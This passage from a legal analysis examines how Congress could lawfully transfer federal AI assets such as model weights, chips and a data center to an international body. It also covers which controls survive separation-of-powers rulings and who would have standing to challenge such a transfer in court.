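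*Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976) concerned regulation, not disposal. After a rancher complained about wild burros on federal land, New Mexico's livestock board rounded up 19 of them and auctioned them. Federal officials demanded them back under a 1971 act protecting the animals, and the Court unanimously upheld the act. It repeated that the power over public land is "without limitations", but acknowledged in the same sentence that it had not settled the "furthest reaches" of the clause. It also wrote that courts must eventually review what Congress does under the clause, though the judgment belongs mainly to Congress. *Kleppe* therefore supports strong deference to Congress, but not quite unlimited power.

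### Property held in trust

Another line of cases describes federal land as a trust. In *Light v. United States* (1911), Fred Light, a Colorado rancher, had let his cattle graze in a federal forest reserve without a permit. He argued that the government held public land in trust for the people of the states, and had violated that trust by creating the reserve without Colorado's consent. The Court agreed that the government held the land in trust for the people of the whole country, but held that Congress, not the courts, decides how to administer that trust.

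Reed wrote in *Alabama v. Texas* that the United States holds property in trust for its citizens in one sense, but not as a private trustee does. In his view, Congress must use the property as it thinks best for the nation's future, and courts could not review that choice.

In *A Historical Reassessment of Congress's "Power to Dispose of" the Public Lands*, Schmitt (2018) finds a more substantial limit in the history of congressional debates. He argues that the dominant view since the original states first ceded their western lands has been that Congress must use federal land for the common benefit. Defenders of federal ownership cited this principle to oppose giving land to the states where it lay.

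On Schmitt's account, Congress would need to explain how a gift to an international body benefits Americans generally. But courts seem unlikely to enforce this principle. The Submerged Lands Act favored a few states over the rest, which the principle was supposed to prevent, yet the Supreme Court denied other states leave to file complaints. A gift to an international body would at least treat all the states alike.

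Other scholars read the clause more narrowly, but their arguments have little to do with gifts. According to Schmitt, Natelson believes that the United States may keep land only for purposes listed elsewhere in the Constitution and must dispose of the rest. That theory does not limit what the government can give away. In *State and Federal Power over Federal Property*, Engdahl (1976), then an assistant attorney general of Colorado, called several official claims about federal power over such property "demonstrably unsound". He was mainly concerned with how much authority the states retain over it. His argument might matter if Congress tried to exempt a federal data center from Tennessee law, but it would not stop Congress from giving the building away.

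Legal Planet's *Taking Article IV Seriously* argues that the Property Clause, like the rest of Article IV, deals with relations between the states, and that Congress represents the states better than the President does. That is a reason for Congress to choose the recipient and main terms of the transfer itself, even if it could lawfully leave them to the President.

### Gifts to foreign recipients

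The Property Clause does not require the government to charge a price or choose an American recipient. Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary, which Schmitt quotes, lists "to give away" as a meaning of "to dispose of". *Light* compares the government's rights over its land to those of an ordinary owner, who can give property away.

In the Panama Canal Act of 1979, Congress approved free transfers of property to Panama, and several aid statutes let the President give equipment to other countries. No court appears to have struck down such a law because the recipient was foreign or paid nothing.

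The best objection is that *Light* refers to "national and public" purposes, and a gift to foreigners might serve neither. Secretary of War Henry Stimson answered a similar objection in 1941, when he told senators that the United States was buying its own security by supplying Britain. Congress could find that an international body would reduce the danger from AI systems built abroad. Courts rarely overrule Congress on such questions, though opponents might think the finding naive.

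Other parts of the Constitution still apply. The government must compensate private owners whose property it takes, Congress must give officials some guiding principle when it delegates choices to them, and anyone who exercises significant federal authority under the act must be properly appointed.

### Lend-Lease

The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941, passed six months after the destroyers deal, gave the President unusually broad power to dispose of property. The Act let him authorize any agency to "sell, transfer title to, exchange, lease, lend, or otherwise dispose of" defense articles to the government of any country whose defense he considered vital to that of the United States (National Archives, *Lend-Lease Act (1941)*).

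The Lend-Lease Act applied despite any other law. Before disposing of existing equipment, officials had to consult the head of the Army or Navy, but nobody had to certify that the equipment was unneeded. In return, the United States could accept payment, property or "any other direct or indirect benefit which the President deems satisfactory", so a President could treat Britain's survival as sufficient benefit.

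The act defined defense articles to include any industrial article for defense, which would cover chips. It also let officials share "defense information", including designs and prototypes, but only if it related to an article the United States had supplied. A modern act with the same wording might let an agency send model weights along with the chips that run them, but not on their own. An international body would also fall outside the act because it is not the government of a country.

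Congress kept several controls:

- It set a limit of $1.3 billion on articles bought with earlier appropriations.
- A recipient could not pass on an article or information, or let outsiders use it, without the President's consent.
- The President had to report to Congress at least every 90 days.
- Contracts had to protect Americans who held patents on the articles.
- The main powers were to end on June 30, 1943, although officials could carry out existing agreements for three more years.

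The Supreme Court never ruled on whether Lend-Lease was constitutional. The act is still good evidence of what Congress believed it could do, though Congress passed it in a war emergency and later extended it several times.

### German patents at a low price

*United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.*, the 1926 case about seized German patents, shows how little the government may charge. After the First World War, the official in charge of enemy property sold the patents to a new American corporation for $271,850. The corporation had to hold them for the benefit of American industry and license them to qualified American firms on equal terms. A lower-court opinion in the case also lists free licenses for the United States among the conditions of sale.

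The government later sued to cancel the sales. Francis Garvan, the official who sold the patents, was also president of the corporation that bought them, and the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the price was far below what the patents were worth. The Court still upheld the sales. A 1918 amendment had let the official dispose of enemy property "as though he were the absolute owner thereof", and President Wilson had approved the transactions.

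The decision suggests that clear statutory language can protect a recipient if a later administration regrets the deal. No such language authorized the tax collector in *Royal Indemnity* to release the bond, so his release did not bind the government. An international body should want an act that expressly authorizes a transfer to it at no charge, so that nobody can later argue the law required a fair price.

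The Court also noted that the price would not have been just compensation if the patents' owners had not been enemies. This matters for the seized weights in the invented package because they belong to an American developer.

### Iraqi and Russian state assets

In 2001 Congress amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to let the President confiscate certain foreign property during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States. On March 20, 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, President George W. Bush used this power to vest title to about $1.7 billion of frozen Iraqi government funds in the US Treasury. The administration spent the money in Iraq, partly on salaries and pensions for Iraqi public employees. The statute requires the government to use confiscated property for the benefit of the United States, so the administration evidently thought that paying these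 employees met that requirement.

The REPO for Ukrainians Act of April 2024 provides more detailed controls. It covers Russian state assets in the United States, which Congress estimated at $4 billion to $5 billion out of about $300 billion frozen worldwide. The text appears with a commentary by a State Department lawyer, Weatherall, in *Introductory Note to the Rebuilding Economic Prosperity and Opportunity for Ukrainians Act*. The act works as follows:

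1. Banks report the Russian state assets they hold to the Treasury.
2. The President certifies to Congress that seizing assets is in the national interest and that the United States has coordinated with the other G7 countries. The President must also certify either that an international compensation body has asked for the assets, or that Russia is still at war or has not compensated Ukraine.
3. After 30 days, the President may seize the assets. Title vests in the United States, which may use the money only for the purposes in the act.
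4. The money goes into a Ukraine Support Fund. The President must sell any other property and deposit the proceeds.
5. The Secretary of State may spend the fund on aid to Ukraine or contribute to an international body that compensates it. Congress gets at least 15 days' notice and can block a payment by passing a law. The President must also certify that a plan exists to account for the money.

The seizure power expires in April 2029, or earlier if the war ends and Russia settles its debt to Ukraine.

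This is the closest existing model for the invented package, because it gives title to the United States and then lets the government pay an international body. But the body can receive only money. If the Russian government owned 10,000 AI chips in Virginia, the President would have to sell them and could not send the body the chips. An act for AI assets would need to let the government transfer the assets themselves.

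The REPO Act has seen little use. It permits but does not require the President to seize the assets, and Wilson (2026), in *US Congress Can Make Russia Pay for Its War Crimes*, wrote in June that the last two Presidents had been reluctant to do so. The U.S. Congress' *REPO for Ukrainians Implementation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that a Senate committee approved in October 2025, would let the President move the assets into the fund without confiscating them. It also provides for payments of at least $250 million to help Ukraine at least every 90 days, but under its wording the Secretary of State "may" make them, so a reluctant administration could still argue that they are optional. A third bill, from a group of senators in June 2026, would let Ukraine buy military equipment with confiscated assets, according to European Pravda's *Заморожені активи РФ* (2026).

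The House's Ukraine Support Act would instead finance a reconstruction fund with a 100 percent tax on the income from blocked Russian assets. Bureaucracy Times' *Bill Busters* (2026) reports that the fund depends on a section of the tax code that does not exist and that the bill never creates. The REPO Act has a smaller error of this kind, which the Senate bill would correct, in that its ban on releasing Russian assets cites the wrong subsection for an end date. A transfer act that miscited its main authority could leave the international body with doubtful title to the assets.

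The laws on German, Iraqi and Russian assets all dealt with the property of enemies or foreign governments. None of them would let the President take model weights from an American developer and give them away.

### Controls that Congress cannot keep

Congress may want to supervise a gift after authorizing it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled out the simplest method, the legislative veto. The Attorney General had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. An immigration law let either house of Congress cancel the suspension, and the House did so. The Court held that the House's vote was a legislative act, so it needed the Senate's approval and presentation to the President. Weeks later, the Court upheld rulings against vetoes by both houses acting without the President.

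Lend-Lease contained a veto of that second kind. Both houses could end the President's powers early by a concurrent resolution, which the President does not sign. According to Milestone Documents' *Lend-Lease Act*, Roosevelt thought the provision unconstitutional. He signed the act anyway because he needed the rest of it. After *Chadha*, a transfer act could not let the House, or both houses together, stop a shipment of chips by resolution alone.

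Congress cannot avoid this rule by putting its members on a supervisory board. In 1986 it authorized a 50-year lease of Washington's two federal airports, National and Dulles, to a regional authority created by Virginia and the District of Columbia. Some members feared that the authority would move flights from National, which is close to the Capitol, to the more distant Dulles. The act therefore required the authority to accept a review board, made up of nine members of Congress, that could veto its major decisions.

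In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down the board by 6 votes to 3. It held that the board was unconstitutional whether its power was executive or legislative, because Congress cannot give executive power to its own agents and must use legislative power by passing laws. The authority's defenders argued that Congress could attach conditions to federal property just as it does to federal grants. The Court replied that the grant cases concerned the balance between the federal government and the states, not the separation of powers within the federal government.

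The majority looked at who had insisted on the airports board and whose interests it protected. For the same reasons, Congress would probably lose if it refused to transfer its chips to an international body unless the body's charter established a committee of members of Congress. A drafter might argue that the charter would not be federal law, much as Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the Court was using the separation of powers to invalidate a body created under state law.

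After the decision, Congress tried again with a board that could only make recommendations and delay the authority's actions. The D.C. Circuit struck down that board too, in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994). The original act had barred the authority from making major decisions if a court disabled the review board, so Congress's unlawful condition put the airports' management at risk. A similar freeze on decisions about AI chips would be costly because the chips lose value every month.

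Congress should also avoid making a delivery depend on approval from GAO. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the head of GAO could not carry out laws, because Congress can remove him. If the international body agrees, GAO can still inspect its records and report what it finds.

### Controls that Congress can keep

Congress can limit how a recipient uses federal property. In 1913 it gave San Francisco the right to use public land in and around Yosemite for water and electric power, on the condition that the city not sell the power to a private company for resale. The city later distributed its power through a private utility, and the federal government sued. In *United States v. San Francisco* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the condition and ordered the city to comply. The opinion, like others on the Property Clause, calls Congress's power "without limitations", and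 the Court used the phrase to support a restriction on a gift.

A use limit would be harder to enforce against the international body than against San Francisco. The city was subject to federal courts, but the body might claim immunity. Congress could require the body to waive its immunity in a written agreement before it receives any assets.

Congress can also require reports, certifications and waiting periods, as the REPO Act does. During the waiting period, Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which is lawful because it goes to the President like a bill. But the President would probably veto a resolution against his own transfer. With every member voting, 34 senators or 146 representatives could sustain the veto.

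Congress would keep more control if it authorized the transfer in stages. The act could authorize the first 5,000 chips now and leave the second half for a later law. A President who wanted the second half delivered would then need majorities in both houses. If the act authorized all the chips at once, Congress would need a new law to stop the second half, and the President could veto that law and sustain the veto with just over one-third of either house. Staging is lawful because Congress is giving less authority at the start. But the body could not count on receiving the second half, and other members might hold back their own contributions while they waited.

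Congress should include a return clause in the original gift, so that the property goes back to the United States if the body breaks a condition. If Congress gave the chips outright and later took them back from an American data center, the body might have a claim for compensation. The Supreme Court recognized such a claim by a Russian company in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931).

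The clause should also specify how the return happens. Congress once granted Wisconsin land for a railroad on the condition that unsold land would return to the United States if the state did not finish the line in ten years. The state never built it, but the Supreme Court held in *Schulenberg v. Harriman* (1874) that Wisconsin kept its title until the United States acted to reclaim the land, through a court or an act of Congress. A transfer act could avoid the delay of a lawsuit or further legislation by letting a named official declare a breach.

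Return clauses work well for land and acceptably for chips, though a five-year-old chip may not be worth returning. They hardly work for model weights, which are easy to copy, so Congress should require the body to meet most conditions before it receives the weights.

### What a sound transfer act would contain

An act for the invented package could begin with clauses that apply to every asset:

1. **Purpose.** Congress finds that the transfer will serve the United States, and explains how.
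2. **Recipient and assets.** The act names the body and identifies each asset precisely, by serial number for chips and by a digital fingerprint for the file of weights.
3. **Authority.** A named official may convey the assets without payment, despite Title 40 and any finding that the government still needs them. The act also states whether export controls and rules on classified information continue to apply.
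4. **Certification.** Before each delivery, the President certifies that the body has met security standards, waived immunity for disputes about the gift, and given the United States a veto over further transfers. Delivery cannot begin for 30 days.
5. **Stages.** The official may deliver only the first stage. Later stages need a new law.
6. **Use.** The body may use the assets only for listed purposes and may not pass them on without American consent.
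7. **Reports.** The President reports to Congress every 90 days on deliveries, uses and breaches.
8. **Return.** A named official may declare a breach and reclaim whatever the United States can physically or legally recover.
9. **Other people's rights.** The official may convey only what the United States owns and must respect existing licenses, leases and patents.
10. **Expiry.** The power to make new deliveries ends after three years.
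11. **Invalid conditions.** If a court strikes down a condition, deliveries stop until Congress acts, but the body keeps what it has already received.

The eleventh clause matters because the Court in *Chadha* struck down the legislative veto but left the Attorney General's power in place. Unless the act clearly instructs otherwise, a court might similarly strike down a control on the transfer but leave the President free to complete it.

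The act would also need terms for each kind of asset:

| Asset | What the act should authorize | Main conditions | Remedy for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One copy, with a license for any patents, copyrights and trade secrets the government holds | The body runs the model only on approved machines and does not publish it. The United States keeps part of the decryption key until the body passes a security test. | The United States withholds updates and support. It may demand deletion but cannot easily prove it. |
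| 10,000 chips | Title to four batches of 2,500, each worth $100 million at the purchase price | The body keeps the chips at approved sites and does not resell them. | Title to the chips returns, and undelivered batches stay with the United States. |
| Building and land | A ten-year lease, followed by title if the body has complied | The body uses the site as a data center and allows inspections. State law continues to apply unless Congress provides otherwise. | The United States ends the lease or reclaims the title. |
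| Shares | A stated number of shares, after the official confirms that an agency acquired them lawfully | The body does not sell to buyers on a restricted list. The act specifies who votes the shares and whether review of foreign investment applies. | The shares return to the United States, with any unpaid dividends. |

Leasing the building rather than giving it away also protects the United States if Congress rejects the later batches of chips. The international body would have only 2,500 chips, but the United States would still own the space and power connections for a $400 million project.

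Congress would still need to appropriate money separately for shipping, security inspections and any running costs the United States agreed to pay. The act should leave out the seized weights. If Congress wanted the body to have them, the simplest course would be to buy the developer's rights at a price the developer accepted and add the weights to the list once the United States owned them.

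## Who could challenge a transfer in court, and when

To challenge a transfer of AI assets in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which takes more than a belief that the transfer is illegal. The transfer must have caused, or be about to cause, a concrete injury to that particular plaintiff, and a ruling must be likely to remedy it. Most people who would object to a gift of federal property cannot meet this test, so an unlawful transfer might go ahead without any court ruling on it.

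### Taxpayers and concerned citizens

The main case on gifts of federal property is *Valley Forge Christian College v. Americans United for Separation of Church and State* (1982). In 1976 the federal education department of the time gave a Bible college 77 acres of a closed Army hospital near Philadelphia. An appraiser valued the land at $577,500, but the department charged the college nothing because it expected the college to benefit the public. Americans United, a group with 90,000 taxpaying members, learned of the gift from a news release. It sued under the First Amendment's ban on establishing a religion, asking the court to void the transfer and order the college to return the land.

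The U.S. Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that the group lacked standing. Federal taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government uses their money, because the effect on any one tax bill is too remote and uncertain. *Flast v. Cohen* (1968) made an exception for taxpayers who challenge Congress's use of its taxing and spending power under a specific constitutional limit on that power. The hospital gift fell outside the exception because a department, not Congress, had made the decision, and because Congress had passed the underlying statute under the Property Clause.

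A taxpayer who sued over the 10,000 chips would lose for the same reasons. Even if Congress funded the transfer with new spending, the taxpayer would have to show that it violated a specific constitutional limit, such as the ban on establishing a religion, and a gift to an international body would not violate that ban.

Americans United also argued that every citizen has a right to a government that obeys the First Amendment. The Court answered that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury beyond distress at seeing conduct they disagreed with. It added that the fact that nobody else might be able to sue was not a reason to grant them standing.

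*Valley Forge* was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), a dispute over the ballroom that President Trump is building at the White House. Judges Millett and Garcia (2026), in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*, had upheld an order stopping most of the above-ground work. They found that the Property Clause gives Congress control of the building, that the President claimed no constitutional authority over it, and that probably no statute authorized the ballroom. On August 31 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to suspend the order because the National Trust probably lacked standing.

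The Trust had relied on one member, the architectural historian Alison Hoagland, who visits the neighborhood about once a month and objects to the ballroom's scale. The majority treated her objection as distaste and did not decide whether the ballroom was lawful. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought it was probably unlawful. He complained that a wish to look at the White House cannot support a lawsuit even though a wish to look at a crocodile now can.

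Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) sides with the dissent. Molly Roberts argues in *The Supreme Court's Ballroom Non-Decision* (2026) that the ruling left the law on aesthetic injuries less clear than before. The ruling is also only interim. But an AI safety group that opposed a gift of model weights would have a weaker case than Hoagland, who could at least point to a particular building she visits. The group's members could show they feared the model's misuse, but everyone would share that risk, and courts usually leave widely shared complaints to the elected branches.

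### Members of Congress

When Judge Parker dismissed the House members' suit over the Panama Canal in 1978, he compared them with two earlier plaintiffs. Senator Edward Kennedy had standing to challenge a pocket veto because it had cancelled the effect of a vote he had already cast. (In a pocket veto, a President blocks a bill by leaving it unsigned while Congress is away.) Representative Michael Harrington had no standing to challenge CIA activities, even though a ruling would have helped him in his legislative work. The canal plaintiffs fell between the two, because President Carter had not cancelled any vote of theirs but was bypassing one that they believed the Constitution guaranteed. Parker decided that they had no concrete injury, since they could still vote on canal bills of their own.

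*Raines v. Byrd* (1997) made it even harder for members of Congress to sue. Four senators and two representatives challenged the Line Item Veto Act, which let the President cancel individual spending items after signing a law. The act expressly allowed any member of Congress to sue, but the Supreme Court held that the six lacked standing because they complained of a loss of political power that every other member shared, and because both houses opposed their suit. A year later, in *Clinton v. City of New York*, the Court struck down the same act in a suit by a city and private parties who had lost financial benefits. A plaintiff with money or property at stake would therefore probably have a better chance of challenging an AI transfer than members of Congress would.

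*Raines* left room for legislators to sue in a narrow set of cases, where their votes were enough to defeat a measure that officials then treated as passed. Suppose the House voted down a transfer bill and the President delivered the chips anyway. The members who had voted no might sue on this ground, but *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000) suggests that they would fail. In that case, 31 members sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia after Congress had defeated a declaration of war. The D.C. Circuit found no standing, partly because the President claimed to act on his own constitutional authority and not under the defeated measure. A President who sent the chips under a treaty or a claimed foreign affairs power could make the same argument.

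Congress might instead try to give its members a personal right, such as a right to inspect the data center after the transfer. The D.C. Circuit's *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2026) concerns a similar right. A funding law barred the Department of Homeland Security from using its money to keep members of Congress out of immigration detention facilities on oversight visits. Twelve members sued after officials turned them away for not giving a week's notice, and a district court found that they probably had standing. In May 2026 the appeals court left that ruling in place during the appeal, without endorsing it. Judge Neomi Rao agreed only because the government had not shown serious harm. She wrote that oversight belongs to Congress as a whole and that no statute can turn it into a personal right. The Justice Department has urged the court to throw out the case, according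 to Law360's *DOJ Says House Dems Can't Sue Over ICE Visit Notice Rule*. Even if the members win, a right to inspect a building would not let them block its transfer.

### The House as an institution

The House as a body has a better chance than individual members. In *United States House of Representatives v. Mnuchin* (2020), the House sued over funding for the wall on the Mexican border. It alleged that Congress had approved $1.375 billion for a barrier and that the administration was trying to spend $8.1 billion by moving money from other programs. Writing for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Sentelle held that the House could sue without the Senate because money can leave the Treasury only if both houses agree. He rejected the House's separate claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law for challenging federal agencies, reasoning that once Congress has passed a statute,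 a house has no special interest in whether the executive branch obeys it.

The decision is no longer precedent because the Supreme Court vacated it in 2021 and ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case as moot, as the docket on CertPool shows. A critique in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the standing ruling was probably wrong. But Sentelle relied on an earlier ruling by the full D.C. Circuit, *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2020), which held that the House could have standing to enforce a subpoena. Rao still cited *McGahn* as circuit law in 2026.

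To challenge a gift of chips, the House would argue that the Property Clause lets it block the gift, since no act authorizing a disposal of federal property can pass without its vote. This assumes that only an act of Congress can dispose of property, a view the court rejected in *Edwards*. That ruling would hurt the House on the merits but not on standing, because a court deciding standing assumes that the plaintiff is right about the law.

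The larger obstacle is *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that one house of a legislature cannot assert an interest that belongs to the whole legislature. The Property Clause gives its power to "The Congress", and it has no equivalent of the rule that no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation. Both houses could avoid the problem by suing together, but a Senate that had just approved a transfer treaty by two-thirds would be unlikely to join. The House would also have to bring a constitutional claim, because under Sentelle's reasoning about statutes it would lose if it argued only that the Energy Department had misread section 161(j) of the Atomic Energy Act.

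### States

In *Helms v. Vance*, the four states that opposed the canal treaty claimed to ship more than $10 billion of goods a year by water, much of it through the canal, and feared higher tolls. Courts recognize this kind of injury if the state itself pays the higher costs or loses specific revenue. The states' other complaint, that their representatives would lose the chance to vote, was much weaker. In *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), the Supreme Court held that a state generally cannot sue the federal government to protect its citizens from a federal law.

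A state would struggle to show a comparable financial loss from an AI transfer. Tennessee cannot tax a federal data center, so it would lose no property tax if the international body were also exempt. Job losses at the laboratory might reduce other tax revenue, but courts are skeptical of such indirect losses.

A state agency that distributes surplus federal property might have a better chance of being allowed to sue. If officials declared the chips surplus under Title 40 of the U.S. Code and then gave them directly to the international body, the state agency would have lost a chance to request them for its universities. In a 1993 case about public contracts in Jacksonville, Florida, the Supreme Court held that bidders shut out of a fair competition need not prove that they would have won. The state agency could argue by analogy that it need not prove it would have received the chips. It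 could not make this argument if the government used a law that gives states no priority.

### Owners, contractors and competitors

The developer of the seized weights, asset (e) in the invented package, would have the clearest injury. The steel companies in *Youngstown* got their mills back because no law authorized President Truman's seizure. A developer whose weights were also seized without legal authority could ask a court to stop the transfer and order the government to return or delete its copy.

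The developer would have a weaker remedy if Congress authorized the seizure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a law that let the government use and disclose its confidential test data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but that an owner cannot block an authorized taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. A developer that wanted to keep its model secret should therefore argue that the seizure was unauthorized, not merely that the government failed to pay.

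A contractor could sue if its confidential code or data had gone into the laboratory's model. *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) lets a company use the APA to challenge an agency's decision to release its confidential information. A contractor that claimed only a breach of license would usually have to seek money in the Court of Federal Claims, and that suit would not stop the delivery.

Competitors can often show lost sales. A chipmaker might lose the chance to sell hardware to the international body, and an AI company might lose customers if the body offered the laboratory's model for free. Under the APA, a plaintiff's interest must also be at least arguably among those the statute protects. The law on excess defense articles protects American companies' sales opportunities, so the chipmaker could probably sue under it. Section 161(j) does not mention such an interest.

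A plaintiff with standing can ask a court under the APA to set aside final agency action that breaks the law. The APA does not cover the President, so the plaintiff would have to sue the agency due to deliver the assets. It also excludes decisions that Congress has left entirely to an agency's discretion. The government would probably invoke that exclusion for section 161(j), because that section leaves the national security judgment to the department. The plaintiff could reply that a court can still decide whether the section covers computer chips.

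### Political questions

Even if a plaintiff has standing, a court may dismiss the case if it thinks the Constitution leaves the dispute to the elected branches. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end the defense treaty with Taiwan without a vote in Congress. The Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on a reason. Four justices considered it a political question. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed but thought the case premature, because Congress had not yet confronted the President.

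*Goldwater* would matter most if Congress or its members sued over a transfer treaty. The four justices who considered that case a political question distinguished *Youngstown*, in which private companies had challenged a seizure with large domestic effects. A developer suing to recover its weights would be in a position much closer to the steel companies' than to Senator Goldwater's. The Supreme Court has also read the political question doctrine narrowly since then. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), it held that courts could decide whether a passport statute was constitutional, even though the case concerned the status of Jerusalem.

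Parker also declined to call the conflict between the Property Clause and the treaty power a political question. The House could answer Powell's objection by passing a resolution against the transfer before suing.

### Too early and too late

Courts also refuse cases that are not ripe, meaning that the injury depends on events that may never happen. Parker gave this as a second reason for dismissing the canal suit, because the Senate could still reject the treaty, amend it to require a vote of both houses, or demand changes that Panama would not accept. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit found a challenge to an executive order on elections premature, but noted that the plaintiffs could return if agencies carried out the order unlawfully (Moore 2026, *DC Circuit Rejects Democrats' Bid to Block Trump's Election Integrity EO*).

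The canal plaintiffs warned that by the time the treaty was final, a court might be unable to interfere. Parker declined to assess that argument. More than seventeen months passed between the Senate's vote and the first transfers, which would have left time for another suit.

An AI treaty might not leave such a gap. It could take effect on the day the parties exchanged their final documents, and the laboratory could send the weights that afternoon. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. In the ballroom case, the district court took 26 days to rule on the Trust's request for an injunction, which is quick for a federal court. The government had finished demolishing the East Wing before the Trust made that request, so the Trust asked only to stop construction of the ballroom.

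A plaintiff would therefore have to prepare the case in advance and file when the last uncertain step was over, perhaps asking for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within hours. The plaintiff would also need to know that a delivery was coming, so a 30-day waiting period in the treaty or statute would help even if Congress passed nothing in that time.

To win an emergency order, a plaintiff must show a probable violation of the law, and the judge also weighs the harm to each side. In the ballroom case, the Supreme Court gave heavy weight to statements from intelligence and security officials about the risks of delay. An administration could submit similar statements about an AI transfer, for example, that a rival project would pull ahead if the international body had to wait. A developer would reply that its secrets could never be recovered once the other members had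 them, and judges usually accept that kind of harm as irreparable.

### What a court could undo

If an official had no authority to give property away, the United States generally still owns it, and a later administration would undoubtedly have standing to sue for it. In 1922 Interior Secretary Albert Fall leased naval oil reserves in California to a company whose head had given him $100,000. Congress told the President to sue, and in *Pan American Petroleum v. United States* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of the leases. It also refused to credit the company for the storage tanks it had built for the Navy. That case involved corruption as well as a lack of authority, but an international body that installs expensive equipment in a building with doubtful title could face a similar loss.

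The body might claim immunity from such a suit. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that international organizations covered by the general immunity statute have only the same immunity as foreign governments. Foreign governments have no immunity in disputes over rights in land in the United States. A court could therefore probably hear a case about the data center unless the body's treaty gave it broader immunity.

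How much a court could recover depends on the asset:

| Asset | What a court could order after delivery | What would remain lost |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The laboratory's weights | Deletion of the body's copy | Secrecy, and any copies the court cannot find |
| (b) Chips still in the United States | Return of the chips | Their loss of value during the lawsuit |
| (b) Chips abroad | Return, if the body obeys or a foreign court helps | Possibly everything |
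| (c) Building and land | A declaration that the deed is void, and return of the site | Use of the site in the meantime |
| (d) Shares | Correction of the company's share register | The effect of votes the body has already cast |
| (e) The developer's seized weights | Deletion, and perhaps compensation from the United States | Secrecy |

The data center in Tennessee is the easiest asset to recover because it cannot be moved. Chips in Geneva are much harder to recover because an American judge has no power to send anyone there to collect them. If recovery took three years, the United States might no longer want the hardware.

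Even if the body obeyed an order to delete the weights and proved it had done so, a member country might still have a copy, and engineers would keep what they had learned from studying the model. A challenge to a transfer of weights must therefore win at least a temporary order before delivery. A plaintiff who wins later might get a ruling that governs the next transfer, or money if it owned the weights.

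### Checks outside court

Since few people could sue in time, Congress's own powers matter more than they would for a transfer of land. Its best tool is a ban on using any federal funds to transfer listed assets. The ban would cover shipping chips, which costs money, and even uploading a file, since the employee who does it is paid a federal salary. Officials who knowingly and willfully spend money in violation of the ban can face criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act, though prosecutions are practically unknown.

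The detention dispute in *Neguse* shows how an agency may try to avoid a funding ban. After the district court first ruled against its notice policy, Homeland Security reissued the policy in January 2026 and claimed it was paying for it with an appropriation that the ban did not cover. A ban on AI transfers should therefore apply to money from every act, including fees and earlier appropriations. The President could veto the ban, but might have to veto the agency's whole budget to do so.

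The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can publish a legal opinion on whether an agency had authority to spend money on a transfer. Members of Congress can request one without showing any injury. But GAO cannot stop a delivery, and its opinions often come too late. In May 2014 the Defense Department sent five Guantánamo detainees to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. GAO concluded in August, almost three months after the exchange, that the department had broken the law.

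Congress can hold hearings earlier. The House committee questioned the Panama Canal negotiators before Carter signed the treaty, and it published the administration's legal opinion while there was still time to respond. A committee that suspected an AI transfer could ask the laboratory's director under oath whether anyone had ordered a copy of the weights, who would receive it, and when. The answers might give a developer or contractor the evidence of imminent injury it needs to establish standing.
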